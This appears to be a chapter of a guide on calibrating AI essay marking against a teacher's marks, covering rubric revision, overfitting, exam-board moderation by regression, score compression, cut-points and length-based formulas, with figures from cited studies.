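Examiners have to read the explanation even when their mark was right, because someone who reaches the right mark for the wrong reason may mark other answers wrongly. Example scripts need explaining too. In *Tools for the trade*, a study of how GCSE examiners train, examiners wanted example scripts to carry annotations linking them to the levels in the mark scheme. An experiment in English found that how scripts were linked to levels affected how severely people marked.

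### The same routine for a model

A teacher can take a model through similar stages:

1. The teacher puts the rubric in the prompt, along with the question and any source text the students used.
2. The teacher adds example essays with their marks, ideally one for each mark on the scale.
3. The model marks a few other essays that the teacher has already marked, and gives a reason for each mark.
4. The teacher reads the disagreements, and some of the agreements, looking for the wording behind them.
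5. The teacher revises that wording and the model marks the same essays again, until revisions stop helping.
6. The model marks a test sample of human-marked essays that played no part in the earlier steps.

Only the last step shows how well the prompt is likely to work on essays the teacher has not marked.

Farzi (2024), in *Calibrating Generative AI for Second Language Writing Assessment*, tested most of this routine on ChatGPT 3.5. One experienced teacher marked 60 essays by learners of English on four criteria, each on a five-point scale. ChatGPT marked them first with only the rubric, then with added guidance to deduct little for small errors that leave the meaning clear, and finally with examples of strong, middling and weak work. Agreement with the teacher, measured by Cohen's kappa (a statistic related to QWK), rose from 0.52 to 0.71 and then 0.89. ChatGPT's average total started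 2.45 marks below the teacher's and ended 0.95 below.

The study is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measure of its benefit. Farzi used the same 60 essays at every stage and reports no test on other essays. The figures are also hard to reconcile. The significance test for the last stage implies that the gaps between the two totals varied about twice as much as at the start, yet the correlation between the totals rose from 0.76 to 0.94.

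The teacher's standard can also change during this work. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people experienced with AI scoring try to correct a model's scores by giving it plain-language feedback. Many discovered their criteria only while reading the scores, a pattern known as criteria drift. A teacher who notices halfway through that originality matters more than the rubric suggests should re-mark the earlier essays, or the model will be adjusted to match two different standards.

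### Revising one vague line

Rubrics that make sense to experienced teachers are often too ambiguous to instruct a model well, according to *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading* (2026). Suppose the 150 essays argue about banning phones in schools, and the rubric awards a 4 when the argument is "well developed". The teacher means that the student explains each reason, but the model gives credit for the number of reasons.

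The teacher changes the line to "Gives at least two reasons and explains each with a specific example. Further reasons without explanation do not raise the mark." In this invented case, the marks for three essays change as follows.

| Essay | Teacher | Model, original line | Model, revised line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasons, one sentence each | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Two reasons, each with an example and an explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 |
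| One reason, argued closely and at length | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The revision raises agreement from one essay in three to two in three, but it also makes a previously correct mark wrong, because the teacher never meant to require two reasons or an example. The next revision should drop both requirements and ask only that the student explain the reasons given.

*RubricWorld* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts these two effects separately. For each boundary between marks, such as the one between 3 and 4, it records how many wrong decisions an edit corrects and how many right ones the edit spoils. In the paper's worked example, an edit corrects 6 of 20 wrong decisions and spoils 2 of 80 right ones, but overall accuracy would show only a net gain of four right decisions. On a collection of American school essays, the system's revisions raised GPT-5-mini's exact agreement with human marks from 18%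 to 47%, while the best rival method reached 24%.

The system accepts a revision to the rubric only if the evidence shows, with 95% confidence, that it makes no more than 8% of the correct decisions wrong at each boundary under test. This requires at least 36 decisions that were correct before the revision, all of which must stay correct. A teacher with 30 marked essays cannot meet that standard and has to judge from the reasons whether a revision makes sense.

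Sharply changing a prompt's tone is riskier than clarifying a definition. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, added a short "harsh teaching assistant" preamble to prompts for marking a computer vision exam. This raised the average error of 14 of 17 open-weight models to at least 8 marks out of 35, and three of them gave almost every student zero. Most of the added error came from two sentences telling the model to award the minimum defensible score and never to give partial credit, which contradicted a rubric built on partial credit. The word "harsh" had little effect. GPT-5.5 was less affected, though its average error still rose from 2.43 to 4.43 marks.

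On a second exam, in machine learning, the same preamble improved seven of the 17 open models, because they had been marking too generously. It is therefore hard to predict how much an instruction to be strict will change the marks. If the only problem is that the machine's marks are too high, subtracting the bias afterwards is more predictable.

### Example essays

Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, tested the use of example essays in prompts for marking stories by American students in grades 6 to 8. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B marked 500 stories from each grade on a scale of 0 to 4. One set of prompts was plain. The other, highly structured set defined the skill, described the task, listed what counts as evidence for each mark, and told the model to check whether something irrelevant, such as length,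 could explain its judgement. The structured prompts also explained the evidence and reasoning behind each example essay's mark.

| Prompt | QWK, grade 6 | QWK, grade 7 | QWK, grade 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no examples | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Plain, with examples | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Structured, no examples | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Structured, with explained examples | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

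Examples raised QWK by 0.06 to 0.07 in the plain prompt and by 0.12 to 0.18 in the structured one. This fits what the GCSE examiners asked for, although the explanations may not account for all of the gain. Xiong and colleagues attribute the larger gain to better grounds for choosing the examples. Asking the model to reason step by step, without the structure or any examples, gave the worst results (0.50 to 0.55). The two human markers agreed unusually closely on these stories, with a QWK of 0.94 or more, so a good prompt had a clear standard to match. One teacher's marks on open-ended essays will probably be less consistent.

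Finding an example for every mark can be difficult. If only two of the 150 essays deserve a 6, a random sample of 30 has a 64% chance of containing neither. The teacher may need to take the top example from a previous year. Once an essay and its mark are in the prompt, that essay can no longer be used to test the AI.

### Short rubrics and long ones

A more detailed rubric does not reliably help. *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2025) tested four models, all now old, on 12,100 essays by learners of English, using a 375-word rubric, a 78-word summary of it, or no rubric. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B did better with either rubric than with none, but barely better with the long one than the short one. Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse as the rubric got longer, because it gave higher and higher marks.

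*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, by Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, compares a full rubric with a prompt that gave only the scale and the names of any traits to be marked, such as grammar or organisation. All five models did better with the full rubric when they gave the whole essay a single mark. QWK for the strongest model, Llama 3.1 70B, rose from 0.53 to 0.60. When the models marked traits separately, the full rubric lowered QWK in seven of the ten combinations of model and essay collection and raised it in two. The researchers suggest that long descriptions of several traits interfere with one another, though they did not test this.

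Their figures suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the full rubric mainly changed the level and spread of the AI's marks. Uto's approximation uses the published averages and standard deviations to give a rough estimate of the correlation behind each QWK, excluding differences in level and spread. For whole-essay marks by Llama 3.1 70B, the estimated correlation is about 0.62 with the short prompt and 0.61 with the full rubric. For cohesion, where QWK fell from 0.57 to 0.41, the estimate is about 0.59 with both prompts. Across the whole-essay mark and all nine traits, the estimates for the two prompts differ by at most 0.06, and neither prompt is consistently higher.

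For this model, the full rubric hardly changed how closely its marks tracked the human ones. It changed the level and spread of the marks, for the better on whole essays and mostly for the worse on traits. On cohesion, for example, the model went from 0.12 of a mark too harsh to 0.55. A teacher who compared the two prompts only by QWK could easily mistake this change for a difference in how well the model recognises good writing.

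### Testing whole prompts

The broadest test of prompt design on university essays is Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (2026). GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 153 undergraduate psychology essays from three UK universities, about 50 from each, on the usual percentage scale. The researchers varied three parts of the prompt:

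- **Criteria:** none, a summary of what each grade band requires, or the full rubric.
- **Calibration:** none, the expected distribution of marks, or the distribution plus a warning that models tend to bunch their marks near the average.
- **Strategy:** mark directly; judge substance, evidence and clarity separately before combining them; or choose a grade band, weigh the case for and against it, and then pick a mark.

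Every combination of the three gives 27 prompts per model. The table shows the best and worst results at each university by root mean squared error, which measures the typical gap between machine and human marks, giving extra weight to large gaps.

| University | Best result | Worst result | Giving every essay the average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.8 (Gemini: full rubric, distribution and warning, direct) | 10.9 (Claude: no rubric, no calibration, direct) | 7.0 |
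| B | 9.7 (GPT: full rubric, no calibration, grade band first) | 13.9 (Gemini: full rubric, distribution, direct) | 11.4 |
| C | 6.4 (Gemini: no rubric, distribution and warning, direct) | 10.2 (Claude: no rubric, no calibration, separate judgements) | 7.0 |

The worst combinations had larger errors than giving every essay the average mark. The best reduced the error by only 9% to 16% from that baseline. No combination was best at every university. At university B, the best and worst results both used the full rubric, while at C the best prompt had no rubric. The best and worst results also came from different models, so the gap between them isn't due only to wording.

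The parts of the prompt that mattered varied by model. The choice of criteria accounted for 57% of the variation in error between Gemini's prompts. For GPT, strategy accounted for 35%. For Claude, strategy accounted for 32% and calibration for 24%. With only 27 prompts per model, these shares are very uncertain (the range for GPT's 35% is 8% to 60%), but they don't support using one template for every model. A prompt that worked for a colleague at another school, or with last year's model, needs testing again.

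### Why the tuning essays flatter the result

Corsi and colleagues chose their best combination using the same essays on which they report errors. They warn that this exaggerates the gap between the best and worst combinations, and they have kept 611 other essays for a later test. The problem is overfitting, where a prompt suits the essays used to develop it but does less well on others.

Choosing the best of several prompts is enough to inflate the measured agreement with the teacher. Suppose a teacher tries ten wordings of a rubric on 15 essays, and each wording would match the teacher on half of all essays in the long run. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would match on about 10.4 of the 15 essays on average, or about 70%, by luck alone. Ten versions of one rubric share many of their mistakes, so the inflation would be smaller, but the teacher would still expect too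 much of the winning wording on the other essays. Adding a rule to fix one particular essay makes this worse, since the rule may fit no other essay in the set.

Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, automated the cycle of marking and revising. A model marked ten essays at a time from a pool of 100, compared its marks and reasons with the human marks, and proposed a new rubric. The program kept the new rubric only if it raised QWK on another 100 essays. After ten rounds, the researchers tested the rubric it had kept on essays they had not used to revise or select rubrics.

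On American school essays, QWK improved for four of five models, in one case by 0.47. Starting from a single sentence asking for a rating from 1 to 6, the process produced a rubric that reached a QWK of 0.48, compared with 0.26 for the official rubric. On essays by learners of English, only two of the five models improved. For these essays, revising the official rubric lowered QWK on the test essays from 0.58 to 0.56, even though the program accepted only revisions that had helped on the second 100 essays. The drop is small enough to be chance, but the gain on the second 100 did not carry over to the test essays.

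A teacher with 30 marked essays has far fewer than Harada's 200, and using 15 to revise the rubric and 15 to test it leaves few for either job. If the teacher has marked essays on the same question from a previous year, those can be used for examples and revisions, and all 30 new ones can be kept for testing. A teacher who revises the rubric after seeing the test result has used those essays for tuning and can't test with them again, which is why Pu and colleagues require fresh essays for every revision.

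### What better wording often leaves in place

Refining a rubric can change how a model interprets a criterion and how much weight the criterion gets. Farzi's added guidance moved ChatGPT's comments away from surface errors and towards organisation and argument. Refining the rubric is less reliable at changing how a model uses the scale. All six of Xiong and colleagues' prompts produced too many 2s on a scale from 0 to 4. The worst gave a 2 to about 59% of the stories, compared with 20% for human markers. The structured prompt with explained examples came closest to the human distribution but didn't match it. Llama 3.1 70B's marks were also less spread out than human marks, both for whole essays and for every trait, with either of the two prompts it was given.

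Telling the model about the problem may not help. In Corsi's study, calibration instructions had a clear effect on error only for Claude. Giving the model an expected distribution is also risky, because if last year's class was stronger, a model that reproduces last year's spread of marks will mark this year's class too generously.

Changing one criterion in a rubric may also change how the AI marks other qualities. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) looked inside 25 small open-weight models for patterns of activity corresponding to criteria such as grammar and vocabulary. They then strengthened one pattern at a time while the model marked essays with deliberately damaged grammar, vocabulary or another quality. Strengthening the pattern that matched the damage moved the mark by only about 2% more than strengthening a different one. These models lacked the training that teaches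 chatbots to follow instructions, so the finding may not apply to the models teachers use. A teacher who rewrites the rubric's grammar line can check whether marks also moved on essays with sound grammar.

No More Marking says it has learned a good deal about what makes a good rubric for AI, but that prompting is "probably not as important as everyone thinks". The company gives no figures for this, and its view makes most sense for comparative judgement, where wording that makes a model harsher on every essay leaves the comparisons unchanged. Llama's correlations were nearly identical for short and long prompts, which suggests that much of the effect of wording is of this kind. But in Xiong's study, good examples improved the order of the essays as well as the level of the marks. The rank correlation with human marks rose from 0.72–0.74 with the plain prompt to 0.83–0.89 with the structured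 prompt and explained examples.

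## Turning an order into marks

After improving the instructions, a teacher can correct much of the remaining error by working out one rule from the marked sample and adjusting every mark by it. Exam boards in England have adjusted human examiners' marks this way for years.

### How exam boards adjust coursework marks

Schoolteachers mark some GCSE and A-level work themselves, including coursework, and the exam board checks that each school has kept to the national standard, a process called moderation. A moderator, a trained marker working for the board, re-marks a sample of each school's work. When a teacher checks an AI's ranking, the AI has the schoolteacher's role and the teacher has the moderator's.

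Cambridge OCR's *Moderation and regression* (2026) sets the sample size by the number of candidates:

| Candidates at the school | Pieces of work in the sample |
|---|---|
| Up to 15 | All |
| 16–100 | 15 |
| 101–200 | 20 |
| More than 200 | 25 |

A school with 150 candidates sends 20 pieces, ten fewer than the teacher marks in the running example. Pearson's *Coursework Moderation of Internal Components and Mark Adjustments* (2022) sets the sample at only 15 for a school of that size.

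The moderator may not need the whole sample. *The moderation of coursework and controlled assessment* (Gill, 2015) describes how the board worked in stages. For a school of 150, the moderator began with six pieces. If the school's marks for all six were within tolerance, the board accepted its marks for everyone. If not, the moderator went on to 15 pieces and, if the pattern was still unclear, to 20. The board sets the tolerance for each assessment as a fixed number of marks, such as 2 out of 40.

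When marks fall outside the tolerance, the board fits a straight line to the pairs of marks in the sample:

$$\text{adjusted mark} = a \times \text{school's mark} + b$$

Changing b moves all the marks up or down, and changing a spreads them out or squeezes them together. The usual method, least squares regression, finds the a and b that minimize the average squared gap between the moderator's marks and the line. The board then applies the line to every candidate and rounds the results. If the line would not change any mark by more than the tolerance, the original marks stand.

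### Ten students and a line

In Pearson's example, a school has 20 candidates, the tolerance is 2 marks, and the moderator has re-marked 10 pieces of work. Pearson doesn't print the regression line, but ordinary least squares gives roughly 0.85 times the school's mark, minus 0.1.

| Learner | School's mark | Moderator's mark | Mark from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 17 |
| 5 | 20 | 16 | 17 |
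| 6 | 19 | 17 | 16 |
| 4 | 18 | 17 | 15 |
| 3 | 17 | 12 | 14 |
| 9 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The line corrects the overall level of the school's marks, which averaged 13.2 compared with the moderator's 11.1. The adjusted marks average 11.0. Four of the school's marks were outside the tolerance, one of them by 5 marks, but every adjusted mark is within 2 of the moderator's.

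Some students still end up with a lower mark than either marker gave them. The school gave learner 4 an 18 and the moderator gave a 17, but the line gives a 15. The moderator agreed exactly with the school about learners 7, 9 and 10, yet the line lowers their marks too.

The line also keeps the school's order, including its mistakes. The school put learner 3 five marks above learner 9, but the moderator gave both 12. After the adjustment, learner 3 is still four marks ahead. No choice of a and b can close that gap without also closing the gaps between everyone else. The boards therefore adjust marks only when the moderator broadly agrees with the school's order. JCQ's *Instructions for conducting non-examination assessments (GCE & GCSE specifications)* (2026), the exam boards' joint rules, sets out this condition.

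A line can correct the spread of a school's marks as well as their general severity. Gill works through an example with 15 scripts marked out of 40, where the corrected mark is 0.84 times the school's mark plus 3.62. The school's bias across the 15 scripts was exactly zero, so subtracting the bias would have changed nothing. But the school had spread its marks too widely, and the line narrows the spread by taking 2 marks off the best scripts and adding 3 to the weakest.

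### When no line fits

If the school's and moderator's marks differ far more for one candidate than for the rest, Cambridge OCR treats that candidate as an outlier and awards the moderator's mark, so that one case doesn't skew the adjustment for everyone. In exceptional cases it does this for two candidates. If the differences are too inconsistent for any reasonable adjustment, either the school re-marks the work with the moderator's guidance or the moderator marks all of it.

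Gill lists six checks that a proposed adjustment had to pass before it went through automatically. One was a correlation of at least 0.75 between the school's marks and the moderator's. In June 2012 the board adjusted 22.5% of 35,011 sets of school marks. The correlation was above 0.95 in 82% of the adjusted sets and below 0.75 in only 2%.

Language models usually do much worse. Among the open-weight models that Rangel and Davalos tested, the median rank correlation with human marks was 0.53. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because moderation samples include a school's best and worst work, which raises the correlation. Moderators also see the school's marks before they decide on their own marks, and Cuff (2017) warns in *An exploratory investigation into how moderators of non-examined assessments make their judgements* that some of their habits may make agreement more likely.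 But the difference is large, and it matters because the boards' method assumes that the order is already nearly right.

The boards' reasons for ignoring the moderator's mark also apply less well to AI. AQA's *Moderation of Centre Assessed Work* includes a candidate who got 49 from the school, 46 from the moderator and a final mark of 52. AQA argues that treating candidates differently because their work happened to be in the sample would be unfair. *A method of moderation of school-based assessments* likewise concludes that the adjusted mark is generally preferable to either marker's own. A teacher who has read 30 essays has a better reason to keep those 30 marks, since a model's adjusted mark is usually a weaker guide than a colleague's. Keeping them does create the unfairness AQA describes, because an outstanding essay might get a 6 if it was in the sample and a 4 if it was not.

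From September 2026, the exam boards' joint body, JCQ, bars teachers from using AI as the sole or primary marker of coursework and requires them to review every piece in full. Marking 30 pieces and leaving the other 120 to a model would break that rule, so in GCSE and A-level courses the method is suitable only for work that doesn't count towards the qualification, such as homework and practice exams.

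### Cutting a rank order into marks

A rank order has no marks for a line to adjust, so the teacher can instead choose cut-points, the places in the order where one mark ends and the next begins. A scale from 1 to 6 has five cut-points.

Suppose a model has ranked the 150 essays from weakest to strongest, and the teacher has marked 30 of them. Around the boundary between 3 and 4, the marked essays are these:

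| Position in the order | 88 | 93 | 97 | 104 | 110 | 116 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's mark | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

If the cut comes just after position 93, the essay at 104 gets a 4 instead of a 3. If it comes just before position 110, the essay at 97 gets a 3 instead of a 4. No cut gets both right, because the model put these two essays in the wrong order. The sample gives no reason to prefer either cut, but the choice decides the marks of the 14 unread essays between them.

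Another way is to copy the teacher's distribution. If the teacher gave 6 of the 30 essays a 2, then a fifth of the whole set gets a 2. This is simple and uses the whole scale, but it assumes that the full set has the same proportions as the sample. It also produces the expected number of 5s and 6s even if the model has done poorly at identifying the best essays.

### Score compression

The most common fault an adjustment has to correct is score compression, the tendency to give middling marks to weak and strong essays alike. Rangel and Davalos measured it on 1,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, drawn from the ASAP 2.0 collection. The best of their 18 open-weight models was GLM-5.2, with a QWK of 0.604.

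The open-weight models gave a 2, 3 or 4 in 97% of cases, compared with 85% for the human markers. On average, the models gave 4.00 to essays that humans had marked 6 and 2.15 to essays that humans had marked 1. The median model gave a matching mark to only 3% of the 72 essays that humans had marked 5 or 6.

A larger model did not solve the problem. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had a QWK of 0.578, and GLM-5.2, with 24 times as many, did not do significantly better. Combining models did not help either, because they mostly made the same mistakes and the median of several compressed marks is still compressed. The median mark of the three best models had a QWK of 0.594 and the median of 17 models had 0.535, both below GLM-5.2 alone.

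Part of the apparent compression is only regression to the mean. An essay that one person marks 6 is more likely to have been marked too high than too low, since 6 is the top of the scale. A second person would therefore give such essays a lower average mark, even if that person had no tendency towards middling marks. This affects every comparison that uses the same human marks both to pick out the strong essays and as the standard for them.

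Sunkavalli avoided this illusion by using an older set of essays that two people had each marked, grouping the essays by the first person's mark and comparing the models with the second person. Compression remained for all 11 models on two of the four essay questions. It disappeared on the third and reversed on the fourth, which asked for long stories, so the models gave the better stories relatively high marks.

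Rangel and Davalos found that the median model's marks had a standard deviation 0.62 times that of the human marks. Regression to the mean explains only some of this narrowing. A machine that perfectly predicted the average view of many markers would have a narrower spread than one human marker, because it would lack that marker's random errors. But agreement between humans was 0.745 on these essays, so its spread would still be about 0.86 times the human one (the square root of 0.745).

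### Why a straight line leaves the marks bunched

A straight line seems the obvious cure for compression, since it can stretch the marks apart. But the least squares line usually doesn't do this, because its slope also depends on how well the two sets of marks agree:

$$a = r \times \frac{s_h}{s_m}$$

Here r is the correlation, and s<sub>h</sub> and s<sub>m</sub> are the standard deviations of the human and machine marks. For a model with a correlation of 0.53 and a spread 0.62 times the human one, the slope is 0.53/0.62, or 0.85. Because the slope is below 1, the line moves marks that were already too close together even closer. The line is fitted to minimize the squared error in predicting the human mark, and when the machine's mark is a poor guide, the prediction with the least expected error is close to the average.

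A steeper line, with a slope of 1/0.62 (about 1.61), would match the spread of the human marks. The table compares the two lines for this typical model, using Uto's approximation for QWK and ignoring bias and rounding. The last column is the root mean squared error.

| Adjustment | Spread relative to human marks | QWK | Typical error, in marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Least squares line | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
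| Line that matches the human spread | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| Average mark for every essay | 0 | 0 | 1.06 |

The steeper line has the best QWK, but its error is almost as large as that of giving every essay the average mark. It raises some strong essays to the 5s and 6s they deserve, but also raises many that the model had overrated. A teacher would choose the flatter line to make the fewest large mistakes, or the steeper one to give the right number of top marks.

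The choice of line hardly matters for exam boards. *A method of moderation of school-based assessments* recommends a structural regression line, which allows for errors in both markers' marks and is therefore steeper than the least squares line. But in Pearson's example the correlation is 0.96, and a line that matches the spread of the moderator's marks gives all ten learners the same whole marks as before.

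Sunkavalli tried several adjustments on the Brazilian practice essays, which are marked out of 1,000. The figures are averages over the 12 models, each adjusted with 100 human-marked essays and tested on different essays.

| Adjustment | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Subtract the bias | 160 |
| Straight line | 154 |
| Match the whole distribution of human marks | 178 |

Sunkavalli attributes the poor result of the last method to overfitting, but the models' limited correlation with the human marks may be enough to explain it. The correlations averaged about 0.52, and the human marks had a standard deviation of about 180 points. With those figures, giving the AI marks the same spread as the human marks should produce an error of about 177 points even with unlimited data, and a least squares line should produce an error of about 154.

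Most of the improvement came from subtracting the bias, and 30 marked essays were nearly as good as 100 for this (an error of 162 points against 160). But all of these errors are large. At a pass mark of 600, one severe model wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. After its bias was subtracted, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, which is still about a quarter of the essays.

A flexible curve needs far more marked essays than a straight line does. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested both kinds of correction on machine-marked text, using a collection called UltraFeedback. The straight-line correction reproduced the distribution of human scores about twice as well as the flexible one when each had 100 human scores to learn from, but the flexible one was better with 1,500. A teacher with 30 marked essays should therefore keep to the simplest rules.

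### A formula with cut-points

Rangel and Davalos combined a regression line with cut-points. They took a calibration sample of human-marked essays, used it to build a formula and place the cuts, and then measured QWK on the rest of the 1,000 essays. They repeated this 40 times for each sample size, with a different random split each time. In the fullest version, every essay gets a score s from two ingredients:

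$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\bar{m} + \beta_2\,\ell$$

Here m̄ is the average mark from the three best models and ℓ is the natural logarithm of the number of words. The program fits the three β values to the human marks by least squares. Five cut-points then divide the scores into six marks. The cut-points start where they reproduce the distribution of human marks in the calibration sample, and the program then moves them one at a time to raise QWK on that sample.

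With one sample of 100 essays, the formula came out as

$$s = -6.91 + 0.57\,\bar{m} + 1.39\,\ell$$

and the cut-points as 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03. Rangel and Davalos follow one essay of 610 words, which all three models marked 3. The logarithm of 610 is 6.41, so the essay's score is about −6.91 + 1.71 + 8.91, or 3.7. That is above three of the cut-points and below the other two, which makes the final mark a 4. The human mark was 5.

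All three models gave the essay a 3, and its length raised the score to a 4. With the same marks from the models, the formula would give a 2 to an essay of 200 words, a 3 to one of 400 and a 5 to one of 900. Making an essay about 50% longer raises its score as much as one more mark from each of the three models.

### What 100 marked essays achieved

The table shows the average results with calibration samples of 100.

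| Method | QWK | Human 5s and 6s that got a 5 or 6 | Essays two or more marks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, unadjusted | 0.575 | 9% | 6.6% |
| Best single model with cut-points | 0.538 | 53% | 19.6% |
| Three models with cut-points | 0.621 | 49% | 10.2% |
| Length alone with cut-points | 0.688 | 58% | 6.1% |
| Three models plus length, with cut-points | 0.758 | 71% | 3.2% |

The unadjusted figure is lower than GLM-5.2's 0.604 because the program picked the best model anew using each sample of 100, and with samples that small it sometimes picked the wrong one.

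Cut-points made the best single model worse. Like machine B in the earlier example, it had put the essays into a few groups, here mostly 2s, 3s and 4s, so the program could only change the marks of whole groups, not of single essays. Far more of the strongest essays then got a high mark, but so did many ordinary ones, and the share of essays whose mark was wrong by at least two tripled. The samples were also too small to place the top cuts well, since 100 essays include only about seven with a human mark of 5 or 6. The adjusted model did better than the unadjusted one only with a sample of 400, and then only slightly (0.601 against 0.590).

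Averaging three models' marks helped mainly by creating finer steps. Three 3s average 3.00, while two 3s and a 4 average 3.33, so a cut can fall between two such essays. Asking one model for marks out of 100, or using a scale computed from comparisons, might help in the same way if the finer steps reflect real differences between essays.

Length did better than every open-weight model, whether or not the model's marks were adjusted. Of the four proprietary models in the study, only Claude Fable 5.1 (0.748) and Claude Opus 5.5 (0.734) scored higher than length, each on 50 essays. Rangel and Davalos did not try adjusting these models' marks. Combining length with three models gave 0.758, about the same as the agreement between two human markers on this collection.

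Most teachers will have fewer than 100 marked essays. The next table gives the average QWK for other sample sizes.

| Method | 25 essays | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, unadjusted | 0.540 | 0.564 | 0.575 | 0.588 | 0.590 |
| Best single model with cut-points | 0.496 | 0.522 | 0.538 | 0.571 | 0.601 |
| Three models with cut-points | 0.573 | 0.602 | 0.621 | 0.639 | 0.643 |
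| Length alone with cut-points | 0.648 | 0.676 | 0.688 | 0.697 | 0.706 |
| Three models plus length, with cut-points | 0.716 | 0.742 | 0.758 | 0.762 | 0.771 |

For a sample of 30, the figures would lie between the first two columns. The full formula does well even at that size, but a teacher who leaves length out gains only three or four hundredths over the unadjusted model. These figures are averages, and a single sample of 30 could do considerably better or worse.

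### Why length predicts the marks so well

Human marks in this collection rise steeply with length. The shortest fifth of the essays had an average human mark of 1.88, and the longest fifth 4.07. The rank correlation with length was 0.73 for human marks and 0.42 for the median model's marks. The median model therefore marked the shortest fifth about half a mark too high and the longest fifth about 0.8 of a mark too low. These errors overlap with compression, because most of the best essays are long.

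The models' marks still reflected more than essay length. Among essays of similar length, every model's marks were positively correlated with the human ones, with a median correlation of 0.36. Length also predicted the human marks among essays to which the models gave similar marks. Each measure adds information that the other lacks, so combining them works better than using either alone.

None of this shows that the human markers were rewarding length itself. A student with more to say usually writes more, and fluent writers get further in a timed essay. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, all six AI judges tended to give longer answers to the same question higher scores (median rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74), and those answers had covered more of the rubric. But one group of answer sheets was more than twice as long as another only because of a wordier style, and the two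 groups had almost the same average score (0.868 for the longer group against 0.875).

A formula that includes word count cannot distinguish a fuller answer from a wordier one, and students who learned of it could easily raise their marks by writing more. For these reasons, Rangel and Davalos advise against using length to decide consequential marks, and suggest that models which give it less weight may be closer to what the rubric describes. They recommend calculating the length-only result to show how much of a system's agreement with humans goes beyond what counting words would achieve. Yet their practical advice to schools uses the formula that includes length, because that version matches human agreement. This is hard to reconcile with their advice against using length for marks that matter to students.

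### Using the formula on a new question

Teachers would save a lot of time if an adjustment fitted to one assignment also worked for the next. Rangel and Davalos tested whether it would by fitting each method to essays on six of the collection's seven questions and applying it to the seventh.

| Question left out | Best single model, unadjusted | Length alone | Three models plus length |
|---|---|---|---|
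| Electoral College | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Facial action coding | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Driverless cars | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Exploring Venus | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Face on Mars | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Seagoing Cowboys | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Car-free cities | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The full formula carried over well to most questions, but on car-free cities it did worse than the unadjusted model. Students wrote the most on that question, a median of 436 words against 345 in the full collection, but their average human mark was a typical 2.92. A formula fitted to length and marks on the other questions would have marked these essays too high. At the rate in the worked example, the extra words would add about a third of a mark.

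The test conditions were also easier than a teacher's. Each formula drew on more than 700 marked essays, and all seven questions shared one rubric and one marking programme. Thirty essays from last term, on another kind of task, would be a much weaker basis for a formula. Rangel and Davalos recommend fitting the length term separately for each question when marked essays are available.

### Better marks before the adjustment

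An adjustment can only use information already in the machine's marks, so collecting better information may help more than a better formula. Hong, Yao and colleagues tested this in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), using ASAP 2.0 and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Their system turns the rubric into a fixed checklist. The model decides whether the essay meets each item fully, partly or not at all, and cites evidence from the essay. A formula fitted to human-marked essays then converts the results into a mark.

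With 100 human-marked essays, the checklist system reached a QWK of 0.70. The same kind of adjustment raised the QWK of the model's plain marks only from 0.46 to 0.54. On essays by learners of English, the checklist reached 0.50 and the adjusted plain marks 0.34. A checklist gives the formula much more information because it produces many small judgements instead of one whole number. But longer essays contain more passages to cite, so some of the gain on ASAP 2.0 may still come from length.

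Hong and colleagues also ran the adjustment on another checklist method, CheckEval, and got a QWK of 0.55, hardly better than plain marks. Breaking the rubric into items is therefore not enough. Their own system differs in several ways, including that it requires evidence, but removing that requirement lowered its QWK only from 0.71 to 0.68 with 200 marked essays.

### When the model changes

An adjustment applies only to the model that produced the marks. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same companies, and the general level of the marks shifted in all five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. A teacher who kept the old adjustment after that update would have seen the class's marks fall by three quarters of a standard deviation, even if the students' writing hadn't changed.

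Twenty essays marked by both versions were enough to detect four of the five shifts reliably. The smallest shift, 19 points, needed about 100 essays. This check requires no new human marking, so a teacher can run it whenever the software changes. If the marks have shifted, the teacher can run the new version on essays they have already marked and use the pairs of AI and human marks to make a new adjustment.

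## Choosing which essays the teacher marks

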